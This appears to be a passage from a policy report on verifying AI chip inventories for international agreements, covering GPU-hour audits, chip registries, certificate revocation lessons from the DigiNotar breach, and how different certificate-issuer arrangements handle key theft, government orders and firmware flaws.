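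The auditor should count GPU-hours rather than chips, because two developers can truthfully list the same chips. For example, 4,000 GPUs might serve one developer until noon and another afterwards. The auditor should also check whether two developers claim the same GPU-hours.

The developer can confirm part of the record by having the rented GPUs respond to the auditor's nonces while it is using them. This exposes a cloud company that lists chips it did not supply, but not one that leaves chips out to help the developer. Changing the issuer would not expose such omissions, because neither NVIDIA nor an independent issuer can see who rents a GPU. The auditor depends on the cloud company's signature and should be wary if that company owns part of the developer. A developer can also rent through a front company, and probably only a check of who owns the customer would reveal this.

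### Older chips

Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his scheme needs. O'Gara and colleagues warn that this stock grows while new mechanisms are delayed. A certificate cannot give an identity key to a chip that lacks one, so the auditor has to identify such chips another way.

Shavit suggests permanently joining such a chip to a host processor that can attest. The certificate would then belong to the processor, and the auditor would rely on a physical seal to show that the same accelerator was still attached. An inspector could also record the chip's fingerprint at the first visit. A match at the next visit would suggest that it was the same chip, but evidence of its origin would still have to come from the first inspection and the sales records.

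For chips without a factory certificate, an independent body has a clearer advantage over the manufacturer because most of the evidence comes from site visits. The owner still has to let the inspectors in and show them the chips.

### Chips that nobody declared

The only way to establish that a developer has no other chips is to subtract the chips accounted for from the chips supplied. Suppose manufacturers have sent 100,000 H100-class GPUs to a country. Developers and cloud companies there declare 94,000, and inspectors have seen 1,000 destroyed, which leaves 5,000 unaccounted for. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, the missing GPUs could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations, the EU AI Act's threshold for models that pose systemic risk, in about 58 days.

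Certificates make this calculation more accurate by preventing two developers from declaring the same GPU. Such double counting would make the number of missing GPUs look smaller than it is. Certificates don't help anyone find the missing 5,000, however. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists self-reporting, intelligence and whistleblowers as ways to locate existing chips, and describes them as less reliable than building controls into new chips at the factory.

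*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also proposes using aerial and satellite images and unusual power use to identify suspicious sites, which would then be inspected. Power use works better for identifying very large sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 150 kilowatts. Inspectors also cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, by power use alone.

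The International Atomic Energy Agency's early reliance on inspecting declared nuclear sites contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s, according to Avellar and Grunewald. The agency then began to draw on a much wider range of information about each country. Inspecting only declared AI clusters would leave a similar gap, which a developer could exploit with fairly few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how someone might do forbidden research on a secret cluster, then use the results in a large training run on monitored chips.

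### Who should keep a chip registry

The subtraction needs a registry, a lasting record of each chip's identifier and owner from the factory until its destruction. Shavit would start at the factories, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Inspectors would follow the chips through cutting and packaging to their first owner, and the latest holder would be responsible for any that disappeared. Keeping the record accurate after that is harder, since owners resell, lend and scrap chips. A registry could require both buyer and seller to sign each transfer, so every chip would always have one named holder. *An International Agreement* suggests that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction.

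The manufacturer could start a registry soonest because it already has the identifiers. But the registry would cover only that manufacturer's chips, and manufacturers often lose track of chips once they reach a reseller. Avellar and Grunewald would give the job to BIS, the US export control agency, which can require reports from exporters. They concede that BIS lacks money and uses outdated technology, and that including re-exports would need the cooperation of foreign companies and governments. Shavit prefers an international consortium for checks between states, but none exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also mentions a proposal for a registry on a blockchain, a shared database in which past entries are hard to alter, though someone could still enter a false sale.

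Within one country, the regulator that certifies the chips should probably keep the registry, because it already has to record every chip it enrols. But the same mistake could then appear in both the certificate and the registry, and comparing them would not reveal it, so the auditor should still get the sales list directly from the manufacturer. Rival countries are unlikely to share a full registry, but each could keep its own and notify the other of every chip sent across the border. A chip that left one registry and never entered the other would then show up as a discrepancy, even if nobody knew where it had gone.

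## What to do when a key or an issuer fails

An accelerator's certificate can still pass every technical check when there is no longer good reason to trust it. This can happen when someone copies the chip's key or steals the key that signed the certificate, or when the issuer closes. Someone then has to revoke the certificate, tell everyone who relies on it, and find another way to vouch for the chip.

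### The DigiNotar breach

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, legally binding signatures and the Dutch government's online services. An intruder broke into its network in June 2011. DigiNotar, and later the Dutch interior ministry, had the security firm Fox-IT investigate, and *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reports the findings.

The intruder reached DigiNotar's certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in special hardware, but the intruder did not have to copy them. Staff activated each key with a smartcard, and while a key was active, whoever controlled the server could use it. Some servers signed revocation lists automatically, so their keys must have been active. An issuer of device certificates can reduce this risk by signing its revocation lists with a separate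 key.

The investigators identified 531 false certificates under 53 names, including those of Google, Skype and the CIA, and warned that there could be more. DigiNotar had an automatic test that compared issued certificates with its office records, but the test was out of order until 19 July. It showed the mismatch as soon as it was repaired. DigiNotar revoked the false certificates it could find and believed by the end of July that it had contained the problem. It did not promptly tell its customers or the authorities, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

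DigiNotar had missed a certificate that covered Google's sites. In August, attackers used it on a large scale to impersonate Google to people in Iran. On 28 August, a Gmail user posted a warning that his Chrome browser had shown him. Chrome ran an extra check on certificates for Google's sites, so it rejected this one, which other browsers would have accepted. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, 41 days after it discovered the breach.

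By then, DigiNotar's status service had returned "good" 654,313 times to browsers checking this certificate. The queries came from 298,140 internet addresses, and about 95% of them were from Iran. The service was following the standard, which did not require it to reject a certificate it had no record of. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar began reporting all such certificates as revoked.

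The intruder had controlled all eight of DigiNotar's certificate servers and tampered with the logs, which the company kept on the same machines. Nobody could establish how many false certificates existed, so relying on the genuine ones was unsafe too. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and most browser makers that still trusted the company then did the same. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

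Replacing the genuine certificates took much longer. The Dutch state took over DigiNotar's systems so that users could move to other suppliers in an orderly way, according to a cabinet letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The move took months because an abrupt switch might have halted data traffic in the courts and the tax service, according to the Dutch trade publication Computable. The tax service kept using some DigiNotar certificates after 1 November, with extra precautions. A regulator that had certified every AI accelerator in a country would face the same choice between relying on doubtful certificates and having none.

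The people who suffered most had not chosen DigiNotar. The attackers could have read Iranian users' email and used it to reset their passwords for other services. The Dutch government had to deal with a national crisis, though a later letter to the lower house of parliament cautiously concluded that the consequences had remained manageable. *VASCO Data Security Announces the Acquisition of DigiNotar B.V.* (Lamandé, 2011) reported that VASCO, DigiNotar's parent company, had bought it that January for €10 million. VASCO (2011) expected to lose between $3.3 million and $4.8 million, not counting any legal claims.

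If an issuer of accelerator certificates failed, people who had never been its customers would also bear costs. If a technician needed ten minutes to re-enrol each chip, 100,000 chips would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly ten years of one person's work. A law that creates an issuer should therefore require it to hold insurance or set money aside to cover these costs.

### Lists, online answers and short-lived certificates

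An issuer can announce revocations in a signed list of serial numbers, which verifiers download, or through an online service that answers queries about single certificates. A list protects privacy and works offline. The Open Compute Project suggests a list for owners who want to withdraw a second certificate permanently. NVIDIA uses both methods for at least some certificates. The IETF's *nvidia endorsement distribution api* reproduces an NVIDIA certificate for signing reference values, which includes the addresses of a list and an online service.

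Neither method helps against a false certificate that the issuer does not know about. A list of approved certificates, like DigiNotar's emergency measure, works better, but it should contain a hash of each whole certificate. Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought DigiNotar's software might have been able to create a certificate with the same serial number and dates as a genuine one but a different public key. An online query could not distinguish such a copy from the original, because the query includes the issuer and the serial number but not the chip's key, as the sample in NVIDIA's documentation shows.

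A verifier should also know what response it will get if it asks about a certificate that was never issued. NVIDIA's service can return "unknown", and NVIDIA's verifier then marks the certificate as invalid. NVIDIA's documentation does not guarantee that response for an invented serial number, but an inspector could test this by querying one.

Online queries can reveal a forgery to the issuer. Hoogstraaten and colleagues recommend that issuers watch for queries about serial numbers they do not recognise. If inspectors download lists to protect developers' privacy, the issuer loses this warning. Inspectors can make up for this by checking each certificate against the approved list and reporting any that are not on it.

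The status service also signs its answers with a key, and anyone who stole that key could declare revoked chips "good". The sample certificate for NVIDIA's status-signing key was valid for three years, until 31 October 2026. It carries a standard marker that means verifiers should not check whether the certificate has been revoked. If the key had been stolen, verifiers that followed the marker could have kept accepting the thief's answers until that date, unless NVIDIA had warned them another way.

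An issuer that revokes a certificate should publish the reason, because it affects whether earlier audits still hold. If the owner scrapped the chip, last year's audit is still valid. If someone exposed the key, the auditor has to reopen every audit since the earliest date that could have happened, so the issuer should publish that date too. NVIDIA's current attestation results include the reason for a revocation, along with whether the certificate status response was fresh and properly signed.

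Short-lived certificates make most revocation unnecessary. If each certificate lasts seven days, an issuer that learns of an exposed key can decline to renew its certificate, and the thief can use the key for at most another week. For 100,000 chips, the issuer would sign about 14,300 certificates a day. That is feasible, but it would keep the signing key in almost constant use, which is how the intruder at DigiNotar was able to misuse a signing key. Every chip's certificate would also expire if the issuer were down for more than a week. For an auditor who visits four times a year, a revocation list downloaded on the day of the visit is nearly as good and much less fragile.

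### When the status service is silent

Sometimes a verifier checks whether a certificate has been revoked and gets no response. Web browsers have mostly accepted the certificate anyway, so an attacker who controls the network can defeat the check by blocking it. NVIDIA's verification service instead returns an error code and an empty result if it cannot complete the query, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*.

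The right response depends on whether the relying party can undo what it does next. A customer about to send confidential data to a GPU should wait, because it cannot take the data back. An auditor checking whether certain chips responded on Tuesday can keep that day's signed evidence, record the chips as unconfirmed, and ask about the certificates again on Thursday. If the issuer still has not answered after, say, a week, the auditor should send someone to look at the chips.

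Until the service responds, the auditor can use a stored answer that has not yet expired. The auditor should send queries over its own connection, and can also ask other auditors whether they get answers. If the service fails to respond only to checks on one developer, a technical fault is less likely.

### Why a chip cannot simply get a new key

A stolen accelerator identity key usually can't be replaced, because it is in fuses that nobody can reset. A website, by contrast, can generate a new private key in seconds and have it certified the same day. Issuing a new certificate for the accelerator's existing key would not help, because the thief would still have the key. If the status check shows that NVIDIA has revoked a GPU's certificate, NVIDIA recommends that the user stop using the device or software and obtain a replacement.

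If only the attestation key leaks, the damage is smaller, because a firmware update gives an NVIDIA GPU a new one. The stolen key and its certificate match only the old firmware, so they should be useless once verifiers reject that version. A thief with the identity key, however, could certify any number of new attestation keys.

An issuer can re-enrol a chip whose own key is still secret. If a thief steals the issuer's signing key, the chips' keys are unaffected, and the issuer can certify them again with a new signing key. It can do this remotely if it kept a list of the chips' public keys that the thief could not alter. Without such a list, someone has to re-enrol the chips in person.

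A chip whose factory secret has leaked can be re-enrolled only if it has unused owner-set fuses and the thief has no further access to the chip. Otherwise the chip can still compute but can no longer prove its identity remotely. An auditor should keep it in the inventory and check it in person, because a developer could otherwise remove working chips from the count by exposing their keys.

### When the party under inspection holds the chip

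People with physical access have already extracted attestation keys from some commercial processors. This is a limited concern for a customer renting a GPU, because a cloud company that attacked its own machines would risk its business. A developer under inspection, however, keeps its chips in its own building for years and may gain from copying their keys.

Revocation normally relies on the victim to report the theft, but here the developer is the thief and will not report it. Having more issuers does not help either.

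What an attacker can do with a copied key depends on what the relying party wants to know. With one key, an attacker can pass off a laptop as a protected GPU to many customers. An inspector who counts distinct identifiers is harder to fool, because each copied key can stand in for only one chip. Suppose a developer declares 10,000 GPUs and has secretly moved 1,000 of them abroad. It would need 1,000 copied keys to produce replies for all 10,000. Extracting them would take a team 19 years at a week per key, or about six months at an hour per key.

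In that example, a small number of visits would probably reveal the problem. If 10% of the chips are missing, an inspector who visits 29 chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing.

A developer is harder to catch if it leaves the chips in place and uses copied keys to sign false reports about their firmware. An inspector who connects directly to a chip would get the chip's own report, but the developer could reinstall approved firmware if it knew the inspector was coming. Surprise visits and tamper-evident seals therefore matter more here than the choice of issuer. Without either, remote attestation is weak evidence about the firmware if the developer has the skill to open its own chips.

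### Five failures under three arrangements

Suppose a country has 100,000 accelerators of one generation, all from one vendor. Under the first arrangement, verifiers rely on the vendor, whose ten factory authorities each certified 10,000 chips. Under the second, they rely on an independent national authority that certified all the chips with one signing key. Under the third, five bodies in different countries each certified every chip, and verifiers require valid certificates from any three.

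| Failure | Chips in doubt: vendor alone | Chips in doubt: independent issuer | Chips in doubt: three of five issuers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip's key is exposed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A thief steals one issuer's signing key | 10,000, or all if it is the root key | All, unless verifiers can fall back on the vendor's certificates | None |
| A government orders a false certificate | Possibly all | Possibly all | None, unless three issuers obey |
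| A government orders a refusal | Every chip the order covers | Every chip the order covers | None, unless three issuers obey |
| An issuer closes or may no longer serve the country | All, once the last status answers expire | All, with the same fallback | None |
| A firmware flaw affects the whole generation | All | All | All |

The arrangements differ less in how a failure comes to light and how trust returns.

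| Failure | How it shows | Who can revoke | How trust returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed chip key | One identity answers from two places, or a visitor finds the chip missing | Each issuer, for its own certificate | The owner replaces the chip or enrols a fresh key |
| Stolen signing key | Certificates turn up that are not in the issuer's records | The authority above the stolen key; for a root key, each verifier | The issuer certifies known chips again with a new key |
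| Government order | A refusal shows at once; a false certificate may show only through a leak or a public log | The issuer, if its government lets it; otherwise each verifier can drop the issuer | An issuer beyond that government's reach checks the chips |
| Closure or ban | The issuer announces it, or its status service goes silent | Nobody, unless a successor has the records and the authority | The successor or another issuer takes over |
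| Firmware flaw | The vendor or outside researchers disclose it | The vendor withdraws the reference values; any verifier can reject the version | Owners update, and the chips attest again |

**An exposed chip key.** A single issuer alone decides whether to revoke a chip's certificate. NVIDIA's certificate website has a page for reporting a compromise, but NVIDIA decides how to respond. Five issuers could be slower, because if all five have certified a chip, three must revoke before it drops below the required number. They could instead agree that any one of them may suspend a chip on proof that its key is exposed. Anyone who has the key can easily prove this by signing a message that the chip's firmware would never sign.

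Having several issuers helps most when a signing key is stolen. The thief cannot certify a fake chip with one key, and verifiers can drop the affected issuer while the other four certificates keep every chip valid. This works only if owners collect more certificates than they need. If an owner collected only the required three, its chips would fail as soon as one of those issuers had its key stolen. An independent authority gives some of the same protection if verifiers keep the vendor's root certificate as a reserve. They should use the reserve only for chips already on the authority's list, because a dishonest developer could otherwise use the emergency to add new ones.

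A government may find it easier to give orders to a national authority than to a vendor, because it can appoint the authority's head and set its budget. Requiring certificates from both protects against an order to either one, provided they answer to different governments. Five issuers in five countries are safer still. None of this stops a government from ordering the vendor to sign firmware that produces false attestations.

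If an issuer is found to have obeyed a secret order to issue a false certificate, it cannot easily prove that it obeyed no others, so the discovery could discredit it as thoroughly as the breach discredited DigiNotar. A transparency log would limit the damage. If verifiers accept only logged certificates, inspectors can check the complete list against the actual chips, and the certificates that pass can stay in use.

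If NVIDIA closed or was banned from serving a country, a strict verifier there might reject every GPU within a day, because NVIDIA's sample status answer lasts only that long. The country could keep using the last answers it had, but it would not learn about keys exposed later. An independent authority could keep publishing its own list, but it could not supply firmware updates.

An authority can fail too, so it should name a successor in advance and deposit copies of its records with that successor. The time customers have to switch also makes a large difference. Intel closed its original SGX attestation service more than six years after announcing the replacement tools, while DigiNotar's customers had 17 days between the government's withdrawal of trust and the company's bankruptcy.

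**If firmware has a flaw**, the arrangements differ only in how they can respond. When NVIDIA revokes a driver or VBIOS version, it tells users in its guide to switch to one it has not revoked. An independent authority can also reject the flawed version and set its own deadline for updating. If owners can update 5,000 chips a day, updating 100,000 will take 20 days. An authority that rejected the old version immediately would fail almost every honest developer in the country. It could instead report chips as "genuine, update due" until the deadline.

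The worst flaw would be one that let an attacker read identity keys. An update would stop further theft, but inspectors still could not tell which keys had already leaked, so all 100,000 chips would remain in doubt. Owners could enrol new keys on any chips that allow it. For the rest, inspectors would have to rely on seals, visits and sales records until the owners replaced those chips.
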